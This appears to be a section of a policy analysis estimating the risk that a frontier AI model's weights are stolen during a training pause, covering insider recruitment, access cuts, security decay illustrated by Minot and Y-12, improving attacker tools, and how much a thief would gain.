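Outsiders can also try to join the staff. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes this passage and reports that the filing also warns of state-backed actors and competitors putting pressure on staff after they join. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the filing describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft.

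Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning about pressure is weak evidence that anyone has applied it. The sentence about false identities is stronger evidence because it reports something that has already happened. Anthropic did not disclose how many such applicants there were, who sent them or whether any got a job.

Staff turnover creates vacancies that an impostor could fill. The developer with 200 posts fills three or four vacancies in six weeks and 150 in five years. If one in 1,000 new hires were an impostor who had passed all the checks, the chance of hiring at least one would be 0.3% over six weeks and 14% over five years. A developer can avoid this risk during a short pause by not hiring for sensitive posts. It would struggle to do so for five years, because more than half of the original staff would have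 left by then.

Foreign agencies can also approach people who already have access more than once. An engineer who turns down an offer in the first year of a pause may accept one in the fourth, after running up debts or missing a promotion. The engineer may also become easier to pressure if a parent living abroad falls ill or the foreign government starts to threaten relatives.

Suppose that 1% of the 200 staff would agree to help a foreign agency on the first day of a pause, and that another 1% become willing each year. (Both percentages are invented.) An agency that asked everyone once, on the first day, could recruit two people. If it kept asking, it could recruit up to 12 over five years. If people's answers never changed, asking again would gain nothing, and the risk would depend only on who held the posts.

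Approaching employees also carries a risk for the agency, because they may report it. Suppose 2% of the people it approaches agree and half of the rest tell their employer. The chance that the agency finds a willing person before anyone reports it is about 4%. If only 5% of those who refuse report the approach, the chance rises to about 29%. Persuading staff to report odd offers could therefore help more than trying to predict who might accept one. To avoid being reported, skilled recruiters may begin with a paid consulting job or a conference invitation, which gives the employee nothing obvious to report.

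The Financial Times reported on the contest between recruiters and developers in November 2026. Constantin's account of that report says that state espionage now targets the biggest technology companies, and mentions a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, a data analysis company. The head of Strider, a firm that sells intelligence about such threats, said that Big Tech is targeted "in the same way" as countries. Strider has a commercial interest in that view, but the companies seem to share it:

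- OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and it separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces".
- Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff. It told the newspaper that it also uses strict vetting and access controls.
- Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

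These measures suggest that the companies take spying seriously, but outsiders can't tell how well the measures work. Walls and turnstiles mainly stop employees who don't need access to the weights for their jobs, and do little to stop those who do. The people hired to monitor the staff are also a potential risk and need oversight themselves.

In a recent case, an OpenAI engineer allegedly got around restrictions of this kind. Prosecutors accuse the engineer of hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive meeting room that the engineer had no authority to use, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The engineer had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. OpenAI concluded that the recorder was installed on or about September 28, 2026, and staff found it about two days later. No court has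 ruled on the accusation, which concerns conversations, not weights. Researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) said the case shows why AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

Two days is much faster than the 19 months in Ding's case, though a physical device in a room full of executives is probably easier to find than uploads from an engineer's normal account.

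### Cutting access during a pause

These numbers describe a company in normal operation. During a pause, a developer could cut access, because nobody needs to serve the held model to customers or build new products on it. If the developer reduced the 200 posts to 20, only 35 people would hold one over five years at the same rate of turnover. Assuming each person has a 0.5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of them is compromised is 16%, compared with 83% for 350 people.

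A small group also makes it easier to require two people to approve every action that touches the weights. A theft would then need at least two compromised employees. With 200 people, the chance of having at least two is 26%, so the rule cuts the risk by a little more than half. With 20 people, the rule cuts the risk from 10% to about 0.4%. The true risk in both cases would be higher, because one compromised employee can help to recruit another, but combining a small group with joint approval still looks like one of the best measures available.

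Dean's forecast includes a cut of this kind even without a pause. In 2025 Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees at a leading company could interact with model weights in their daily research, and considered this an important reason such companies did not yet have security that stops insiders. In the scenario, the number of people with access to research secrets falls to between 100 and 300 during 2027 and below 100 after that, as AI takes over more of the research. Real companies may still lack security that stops insiders. Security reviews placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three on a five-level scale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). If the scale is RAND's, level three is meant to stop insiders.

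In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) gives several reasons why it is hard to reduce the number of people with access. US security clearances take too long for the AI industry. Splitting information into small compartments, as intelligence agencies do, would slow research too much. Many technical staff are not US citizens, and companies could not replace them. Some researchers had weights on their laptops, although Thiergart expected that to become less common. These are informal judgments from someone who works with the companies.

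Most of these objections are weaker during a pause, particularly a coordinated one. Thiergart worries about compartments because a company has to keep up with its competitors, and a coordinated pause removes much of that pressure. Clearances that take a year are practical in a five-year pause, though useless in a six-week one. These measures are harder to adopt in a unilateral pause, because the developer may want its researchers working at full speed again as soon as the pause ends.

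How far the developer can cut the number of people with access to the weights depends on what the pause is for. If the goal is to make the model safer, researchers have to study it. Many of them can do so by sending it questions through a controlled interface that doesn't let them copy the files. Research into how the model works internally needs closer access, and somebody has to maintain the servers and tools for it. A developer that wanted 100 researchers to do such work would have to keep a larger group with access or build isolated systems that let researchers inspect the weights without copying them elsewhere.

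Recruiters would also adapt if fewer people had access. If an agency makes ten approaches a year, each person can expect one about every 20 years in a group of 200, but every two years in a group of 20. The agency may find it harder to learn who the 20 are, but it can ask former staff. Cutting the group by 90% therefore reduces the risk by less than 90%. Some of those who lose access may also resent it.

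Cutting access also doesn't undo anything that happened before the cut. If a developer goes from 1,000 people with access to 20 on the first day of a pause, the other 980 will still have had access recently. On Dean's assumption, at least one of the 1,000 was almost certainly compromised already and may have taken a copy of the model. Some may also have copies on laptops, which changing server permissions does not erase. A developer that expects to hold a model would do better to cut access before the final stage of training.

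## Whether security strengthens or weakens as a pause continues

A developer that limits access to its model weights on the first day of a pause has to maintain those limits for as long as the pause lasts. Over several years, it may add more defenses or let the first ones lapse. In a long pause, whether security improves or weakens can matter more than how good it was at the start.

### Three paths for the hazard rate

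If the hazard rate starts at h a month and doubles every D months, the monthly hazards over T months add up to

h × (D / ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. If the hazard halves every D months, the last factor becomes 1 − 2^(−T/D). As before, the cumulative theft probability is 1 − exp(−sum). The rates in the table are invented.

| Hazard rate per month | Theft within 6 months | Within 24 months | Within 60 months | Hazard at month 60 |
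|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 6% | 21% | 45% | 1% |
| Starts at 2%, halves every year | 10% | 23% | 29% | 0.06% |
| Starts at 1%, doubles every two years | 6% | 29% | 80% | 5.7% |

The developer whose security is improving starts from a worse position, so it has the highest risk of the three for any pause shorter than about 17 months. For pauses longer than about 28 months, it has the lowest. Its total risk never rises above about 29%, however long the pause lasts, whereas the total risk for each of the other two approaches 100%.

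Over a long pause, whether the risk of theft is rising or falling can matter more than where it starts. A developer whose monthly risk starts at 0.5% and doubles every two years has a 55% risk of theft over five years. One whose monthly risk starts at 4% and halves every year has a 49% risk. Over six months, the same two developers face risks of 3% and 18%, so the starting level matters most in a short pause.

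### What a developer can fix while it waits

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one large hardening effort. The security team began a company-wide drive in early April, months before the summer's incidents and pauses, after deciding that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". As part of this drive, Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers. Some researchers also moved from pretraining to security work, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

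During the drive, Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights. It blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired old configurations. Most of the reassigned teams had met their exit criteria by early summer, so the work took roughly two or three months. That is longer than a six-week pause but a small part of a two-year one. Anthropic gave no estimate of how much the drive reduced the risk of theft.

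The drive did not require a pause in training, but a pause would have removed some of the reasons for the drive. Anthropic said its exposure was growing because Mythos had become a worthwhile target for well-resourced attackers, the usual access controls were no longer adequate for autonomous agents, and the company kept building new infrastructure. A pause can slow the building and let the developer restrict its agents, though it doesn't make a trained model less attractive to thieves. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports the company's warning that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. That problem eases while a pause lasts.

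A freeze also gives staff time to work through a backlog. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments (tasks used to train models by reward) for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Staff had been producing environments faster than they could check them. The problems affected how models behave and had little to do with theft, but unchecked permissions and forgotten servers can build up similarly.

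Anthropic also admits that the spring's work did not cover its evaluations, especially those run by outside testers. The July incidents happened in these evaluations, where the company had been relying largely on a single layer of defense. Efforts to harden security tend to improve the systems people are already thinking about. A long pause leaves time for more rounds of this work, if someone still wants to fund them.

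Staff freed by a pause may not move to security work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, during the current delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from training and running frontier models to projects that include alignment. Alignment work may be the better use of their time, but much of it involves running models.

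### Keeping the model in storage or in use

How far a developer can tighten security depends on whether anyone is using the held model. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team, concluded that "complexity is your enemy" after going through the parts of an AI company that an attacker can target. These include employees' computers, email, shared documents, code stores, training servers, outside software and the systems that serve customers.

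If nobody needs the model during the pause, the developer can remove nearly all of its exposure to theft. It can encrypt the files, put them on drives with no network connection, and divide the key among several people. A thief would then need both a drive and the key.

Safety research brings back much of the complexity, because researchers need servers, accounts, tools and software updates. One compromise is to take the model out of storage only for planned periods of research. Suppose the chance of theft is 1% a month while the model is running and 0.1% a month while it is in storage. The five-year risk is 45% if the model runs throughout, 6% if it never leaves storage, and 18% if it runs for three months of every year. The reduction in risk would be smaller if an intruder could stay hidden in the research systems until the next period of use.

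Storage has its own weakness because nobody has an everyday reason to check on the files. Staff can forget that an old backup exists or lose track of who holds the parts of the key. They may also stop taking the routine seriously, as happened with some much more dangerous stored objects.

### The checks that failed at Minot

In late August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 bomber with two sets of six cruise missiles, believing that none carried nuclear warheads. One set did, and on August 30 the plane flew 1,400 miles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Senator Carl Levin said that nobody missed the armed missiles for over 36 hours, according to UPI's *Lack of focus on U.S. nukes 'extreme'* (2008).

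The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) describes how four checks failed at Minot Air Force Base. The crew that opened the storage building should have checked what each missile carried, and three other groups should have checked again before takeoff. If each check failed 10% of the time independently of the others, all four would fail together only once in 10,000 moves. The checks at Minot were not independent, because the crews had all grown used to shortcuts.

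The Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that these shortcuts had developed over time:

- The first check should take about 45 minutes and finish before any other work begins. Crews had started hitching up the trailer while it was still going on.
- Placards and orange cones had once marked the unarmed missiles. By 2007 the marking was a sheet of paper somewhere on the rack.
- The Air Force had stopped requiring signed custody forms for bomber weapons.

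Inspectors missed all of this. *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that General Larry Welch, who led the Board's investigation, told senators the scope of inspections had become "more and more limited." Expert panels had been warning of declining attention since 1995.

The bombers went off daily alert in 1991. By 2007 most of the people who handled their nuclear weapons had never served on alert and had come to regard the work as an exercise. The missile and submarine forces largely kept their focus. The wings that operated land-based missiles had no other mission and still used signed custody forms. This suggests that a developer should give the held weights to a team with no other job.

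The comparison is imperfect, however, because missile warheads routinely left the base, which was the reason given for keeping the forms. The missile side also made mistakes. The 2008 report of the Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management lists a mistaken shipment of missile parts to Taiwan in 2006. The broader story of declining focus may also be less reliable, because the Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* argues that this second inquiry drifted from fixing problems into promoting the nuclear mission. The evidence about skipped checks is stronger than the claims about lost prestige.

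Stored weights resemble stored warheads in that staff rarely use them and guard them against something they have never seen happen. But nobody was trying to steal the missiles at Minot. The decline there also took almost 16 years, so the case is more relevant to a decade-long pause than to one of a year or two.

### Y-12 and the alarms that never prove real

Security can also decay in months. On July 28, 2012, three trespassers cut through three fences at the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee and defaced a building that stores highly enriched uranium. Y-12 was spending about $150 million on security that year and had a reputation as one of the safest sites in the country. The US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General investigated the breach in its *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012).

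A camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. Y-12 handled such failures with temporary measures, such as sending an officer to look, and one official said that cost could make these measures permanent. On the night of the break-in, one officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Others heard the trespassers hammering on the wall and assumed they were maintenance workers. Animals had set off many false alarms before then, which might have "numbed" the guards, according to testimony reported by Oak Ridge Today.

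Efforts to improve security caused some of the decay. The workers who repaired cameras also had to install an $85 million upgrade, so the repair backlog grew. A later audit by the DOE Office of Inspector General (2015) found that Y-12 had connected a new alarm system to old sensors and wiring cabinets, which significantly increased the number of false or nuisance alarms.

Headquarters had little warning because its information came from the contractors' self-assessments. Since at least 2010, official reports had described the security systems as working as intended. After the break-in, the department sent inspectors to test the guards' knowledge. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) confirmed that somebody had compromised the test and its answers.

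False alarms and favorable self-reports are at least as likely at an AI company. Suppose a developer's monitoring produces 50 alarms a day and a real intrusion causes one alarm every three years. An analyst who dismissed every alarm would be wrong about only one in roughly 55,000 alarms. Anthropic reports a milder version of this problem in its training work, where human reviewers wrongly dismissed some environments that automated monitors had flagged.

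Staging test intrusions would help. With one unannounced test a week, about one alarm in 350 would come from a staged intrusion, and the developer would learn how many of these its staff catch. People outside the team being tested should run the tests, and they should check that the equipment detects intrusions. At Y-12, testers had checked only whether a device was sending a signal.

### Exceptions, workarounds and fatigue

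The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" for how an organization comes to accept departures from its own rules. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* summarizes her original example, in which NASA engineers repeatedly fixed a problem with the O-rings, the seals in the space shuttle's boosters. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk, until an O-ring failure destroyed the Challenger in 1986.

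NASA made reforms after that accident, then lost Columbia in 2003 after years of accepting damage from loose foam. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that budget and political decisions undid some of the reforms. The safety offices at NASA's centers also never became independent, because their funds came from the activities they were supposed to oversee. A developer's security team is in a similar position if the managers who fund it also want researchers to work faster.

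In a paused company, security might start to weaken when a researcher gets permission for one extra outgoing connection. Nothing bad seems to happen, so the next request is easier to approve. NASA's engineers could inspect damaged parts after each flight, but a security gap may show no damage even after a thief has used it. However, NASA was under constant pressure to launch on schedule. A company in a coordinated pause would have less of that pressure than one whose rivals were still training.

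Suppose a developer's monthly hazard falls from 2% to 0.5% in the first two years, as on the improving path above, and then attention fades and the hazard doubles every year. The five-year risk of theft is 58%. If the developer kept the hazard at 0.5% from the third year on, the risk would be 36%. Most of the benefit of early security improvements therefore depends on maintaining them in later years, when that work may have no visible results.

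Employees can also tire of strict rules without becoming careless or disloyal. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees at two large companies and found that people weigh the personal burdens and benefits of following a security rule. They comply up to a point, after which compliance falls. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, analyzed interviews with 118 employees of one multinational. All of them understood that their information was sensitive, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. But when employees thought an official rule was unworkable, some devised their own substitute, usually without the security team knowing.

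These studies relied on employees' self-reports, and the 118 had volunteered. *Shadow security* also describes ordinary offices, where a leak would do far less damage than the theft of a frontier model. *Confident yet Concerned* (2026) found attitudes partly resembling this fatigue among computing students, who don't face the demands that employees do. None of this research measures how quickly compliance falls under years of strict rules, but it makes it plausible that rules people tolerate for six weeks will fail in the second year. Beautement and colleagues suggest saving employees' effort for the places where compliance matters most, which in a hold would be the systems around the weights.

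Organizations can recover their discipline. After Minot, the Air Force dismissed people, changed its training and created a new command for its nuclear forces, as Air & Space Forces Magazine recounted ten years later. A review after three and a half years found progress but serious remaining problems, and recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units, according to Kristensen in *Defense Science Board*. The Air Force got its warheads back, but if a developer recovers its discipline only after a theft, it is too late to protect the stolen model.

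### Paying to guard a model that earns nothing

A held model costs money to guard and brings in no revenue from customers. Developers have published few figures for their security spending, and those from 2026 mostly cover the monitoring of their own models. *Will Anthropic slow down* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" on its new safeguards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

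Sums like these would not strain a leading developer during a short pause. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow before its stock market listing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on its investor filing. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the listing raised another $81 billion. But the company has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so several years of weak sales could force it to make cuts.

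A developer that puts one model on hold can still sell older ones, but in a unilateral pause its customers will gradually leave for rivals with better products. Ladish guessed in 2024 that security against the most capable states would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget. If the budget fell by half, the same protection would take two-thirds of it. A coordinated pause removes the threat of better rival products, though investors who were counting on rapid growth would still be disappointed.

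Investor pressure is harder to document. Heath suspected that the market would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been public when it paused. Anthropic announced its six-week delay 11 days after its shares began trading, which at least shows that a listed company can make such a decision. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but he also calls a competitive race to the bottom "very real". Mowshowitz reads the filing as a notice to investors that Anthropic will not pace the frontier on its own. Anthropic's delay is short so far, and no developer has yet asked investors to accept a multi-year hold.

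Security staff may leave before the money runs out. Axios reported in August that OpenAI's head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other people who had led safety or alignment work had recently departed. This is only weak evidence that the people who guard weights would leave, because none of the four led information security and they may have left for reasons unrelated to the pause. Still, engineers who enjoy building new systems may not want to spend five years maintaining the security of an old one.

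### Attackers whose tools keep improving

The hazard can rise during a pause even if the developer maintains its defenses, because attackers may get better. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) warned in April that AI is changing how quickly people find and exploit software flaws. This could make attacks more likely to succeed.

The effects of attackers' progress and the developer's progress on the hazard multiply. If better attacks double the hazard every two years and better defenses halve it every year, the hazard halves every two years overall. Every case in the table starts from a hazard of 1% a month.

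| Effect of better attacks on the hazard | Fixed defenses, 24 months | Fixed defenses, 60 months | Defenses that halve the hazard yearly, 24 months | Defenses that halve the hazard yearly, 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 73% | Over 99% | 41% | Over 99% |
| Doubles every 2 years | 29% | 80% | 16% | 25% |
| Doubles every 4 years | 25% | 62% | 14% | 19% |
| No change | 21% | 45% | 12% | 15% |

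The top row might describe a unilateral pause in which rivals' models improve very fast, but it probably exaggerates the danger to a well-isolated model. A better hacking model finds more ways to break into connected software but is much less useful against an encrypted drive in a guarded room. A developer therefore has a strong reason to keep the model in storage if attackers' tools are improving quickly.

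Defenders can use AI as well. Anthropic uses Claude Mythos Preview for defense in Project Glasswing, and has used its own models to look for weaknesses in the sandboxes that contain them. A developer with the most capable model can search its systems with a better tool than attackers have, but only if it keeps the model running. In a unilateral pause, this advantage may disappear within months as rivals catch up. The developer could then buy access to a rival's newer model, but it would have to give that model access to its most sensitive systems.

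In a coordinated pause the advantage should last longer, and attackers' tools should improve more slowly, though they might not stop improving. Hackers can learn to use existing models better or run more copies of them, and a government could keep developing hacking models in secret. Slower progress by attackers also doesn't make up for neglected defenses. In the table, a developer with fixed defenses has a 62% risk of theft over five years when attacks double the hazard every four years, while a developer that keeps improving its defenses has a 25% risk even when attacks double the hazard every two years.

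## How the value of the held weights changes with time

A theft in the first month of a pause and a theft in the fiftieth often aren't equally bad, because a thief gains little from a model it could soon have built without stealing. The probabilities so far leave out this difference. To include it, we calculate the expected loss by multiplying the chance that the first theft happens in each month by what the thief would gain at that date, and adding up the results.

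### Counting the loss in months of lead

Suppose a rival is nine months behind the developer of a held model. If the rival steals the weights on the first day of a unilateral pause, it gains nine months. If it steals them after five months, it gains only four, since it has covered the other five by its own work. After nine months it has caught up and gains nothing. With G for the gap in months and h for the monthly hazard rate, the expected loss from a unilateral pause of at least G months is

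G − (1 − exp(−hG))/h

If a nine-month lead shrinks by one month in each month of the pause, a theft hazard of 1% a month gives an expected loss of about 0.4 months of lead, whether the pause lasts nine months or five years. If a coordinated pause keeps the gap at nine months, every theft gains the thief the full nine months, so the expected loss in months is nine times the cumulative theft probability.

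| Length of pause | Chance of theft | Expected loss, unilateral pause | Expected loss, coordinated pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.5% | 0.12 months | 0.13 months |
| 6 months | 5.8% | 0.35 months | 0.52 months |
| 24 months | 21% | 0.39 months | 1.9 months |
| 60 months | 45% | 0.39 months | 4.1 months |

In a six-week pause, the expected loss from theft is nearly the same whether or not rivals have stopped too. Over five years, it is about ten times as high in a coordinated pause as in a unilateral one, although the chance of theft is the same. In the unilateral pause, about four-fifths of the chance of a first theft falls after the ninth month, when this rival no longer needs the model.

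A unilateral pause has a significant drawback even when the expected loss from theft is low. That loss stops growing because the developer has given up its lead, which is a disadvantage even if nobody steals the weights.

A thief may also gain less than nine months. The weights give a rival a finished model but not the research ideas needed to build the next one, so the rival might use the stolen model for a while and then fall behind again. However, a rival that can use the model to speed up its own research might gain more than nine months.

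### How far behind the rivals are

Recent estimates put the leading Chinese developers roughly four to nine months behind the American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in spring 2026.

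In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding. More careful testing did not support the popular reaction, which Axios summed up in the title *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said China was staying around six to eight months behind, and mentioned a joint US and UK assessment that K3 was probably closer to six months behind in hacking ability. By late November the gap seemed likely to widen, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a figure of up to nine months.

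Nobody needs to steal a model if they can download an equally good open-weight one for free. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

The size of the gap affects the two kinds of pause differently.

| Gap | Unilateral pause, at least as long as the gap | Coordinated pause, 24 months | Coordinated pause, 60 months |
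|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.08 months | 0.9 months | 1.8 months |
| 7 months | 0.24 months | 1.5 months | 3.2 months |
| 9 months | 0.39 months | 1.9 months | 4.1 months |
| 14 months | 0.94 months | 3.0 months | 6.3 months |

*Expected loss of lead at a hazard of 1% a month.*

Doubling the gap doubles the loss in a coordinated pause but roughly quadruples it in a unilateral pause, because the thief both gains more from each theft and has twice as long in which a theft is worthwhile.

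All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, and a held model may be better than any of them. If it is three months ahead of the best public model, and the rival is seven months behind that public model, the real gap is ten months. The expected loss in a unilateral pause is then 0.48 months, twice the loss calculated from the seven-month public gap.

A gap measured during a race may also differ from the gap during a pause. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which depends on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. The homegrown part would keep growing during an American pause,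 but the derived part might grow more slowly because there would be fewer new American models to learn from.

### Cheaper training and blocked distillation

The computing needed to match a given model tends to fall with time. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train the original GPT-4, which it released in March 2023 and which scores 126 on the index. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took one-fifth as much computing and scores 146. That 20-point gap is about two and a half times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The computing needed to match GPT-4 therefore fell by more than a factor of five within three years of its release.

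The computing needed to reach a given score can also fall much faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 both score 142, but the DeepSeek model took about an eighth as much computing.

Part of that saving may have come from distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the advisory behind September's news reports, lists Claude 3.7 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. The agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained this way. Estimates of training compute also leave out the computing that American companies used to produce the answers DeepSeek trained on. The advisory's details need some caution, because it dates DeepSeek's campaign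 to between late 2024 and mid-2025 but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later.

If the agencies are right about Kimi K3, distillation can work within weeks. They write that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, a public model. Fable 5 was released in June 2026 and K3 on July 16, so Moonshot had less than seven weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the six Chinese companies' development strategy.

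Rivals can't distill a model while it is held, which slows them down and makes theft more attractive, although they can still distill older models and those of companies that haven't paused. Theft also saves more work than distillation, because a thief with the finished weights can skip the whole training process. According to McGuire, distillation replaces only part of that process, and developers still need a lot of computing power for the rest.

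Other routes to capable models are closing as well. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that new American rules on overseas data centers and OpenAI's and Anthropic's stronger blocks on distillation are delaying models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

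If each release still brought the same improvement, a 12-month interval between releases would halve the speed of progress. A rival nine months behind would then need 18 months to catch up, and the expected loss in a unilateral pause would rise from 0.39 to 0.76 months. If the rival also tried harder to steal the weights because its other options had closed, raising the hazard of theft to 1.5% a month, the expected loss would be 1.1 months. Restrictions on chips and distillation therefore help a developer to pause without losing its lead, but they also increase how much it would lose if its weights were stolen.

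Falling training costs reduce the value of the held weights, even in a coordinated pause. An agreement might limit large training runs but let researchers keep publishing better methods, or let trailing developers catch up to an agreed ceiling. If the gap halved every two years for such reasons, the expected loss would be 1.4 months after two years and 2.1 after five, compared with 1.9 and 4.1 if the gap stayed fixed. The factor of ten between the two kinds of pause would shrink to about five. How much a coordinated pause raises the stakes of theft therefore depends partly on whether it also covers research and smaller training runs.

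### Misuse by groups that could never train the model

Months of lead are a sensible measure of loss when the thief is a competing developer or state, but not when it is a criminal or terrorist group, because such a group would never train a model like this itself. If stolen weights reach such a group, directly or through someone who sells or leaks them, the danger lasts until other people have defenses against what the model can do, or until the group could get an equally capable model legally.

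Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing such groups by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Time horizon matters in a long pause because a group willing to work on a plan for years can use a stolen model throughout.

The value of stolen weights depends on how capable the freely available models already are. In the summer of 2026, a stolen copy of a leading American model would have given a thief a great deal more hacking ability than the free models did. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. The most capable models gained full control of the target for an average of 20 flaws, while K3 did so for none. In a simulated attack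 on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

The gap between open and closed models has sometimes been much smaller in biology. Zhang cites OpenAI's August 2025 finding that its open-weight model scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge. By that measure, a group would have gained almost nothing by stealing the closed model. The comparison is over a year old, though, and closed models may have moved further ahead since.

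Open-weight models usually catch up with closed ones within months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI regards this gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities. It cautions that open-weight developers may take longer to match the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

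In a unilateral pause, then, a free model might make the stolen one redundant within a year. A coordinated pause that includes open-weight developers would prevent this, and the stolen copy would stay dangerous until defenses arrived. If defenses take T months from the start of the hold, the expected time during which someone has a stolen copy and the defenses are missing is

T − (1 − exp(−hT))/h

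This is the earlier formula with T in place of G. At a hazard of 1% a month, the expected exposure is 2.7 months if defenses take two years and 14.9 months if they take five. Finishing them in two years instead of five cuts the exposure by more than 80%, because it removes the later years, when a theft is most likely to have happened already. These figures apply to misuse only if the stolen weights reach a dangerous group. If that happened after one theft in five, the 14.9 months would fall to about three.

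A coordinated pause gives defenders more time, but this reduces the danger only if they use it, for example by using the held model to help fix software flaws or by screening orders for dangerous biological materials. The exposure would continue after the pause ended, since a stolen copy would still have no safeguards.

Hardware is another limit. McGuire points out that K3 is too large for an ordinary laptop or desktop and must run on advanced chips, almost all of them American. A held frontier model would probably have similar needs. But many groups could rent such chips, and the cost of running models is not a major obstacle. AISI put the price of one long simulated attack at about $85 with two of Anthropic's models, $46 with one of the open-weight models and $1.19 with the other.

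A thief or a developer can also make a smaller version of a model. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that major AI companies routinely distill their best models into lighter ones. Google makes its Gemini Flash models this way. If researchers do the same with a held model during a pause, the smaller version needs guarding too. It would be faster to copy and would run on cheaper hardware, while keeping some of the abilities that led the developer to hold the original.

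### If the developer kept racing instead

Thieves can also steal weights from a developer that never pauses, so the loss during a pause has to be compared with the loss without one. A racing developer soon replaces each model with a better one. A thief that stole a model in January might have an equally good one of its own by October, and would have to steal again to match the developer's latest model.

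Suppose a racing developer always stays nine months ahead and faces the same 1% monthly hazard of theft. Each stolen model is better than the rival's own for nine months. The table compares how long, on average, the rival would have a stolen model that was better than any it could build itself.

| What the developers do | Over 24 months | Over 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause | 0.4 months | 0.4 months |
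| Keep racing | 1.7 months | 4.8 months |
| Coordinated pause with a fixed gap | 2.7 months | 14.9 months |

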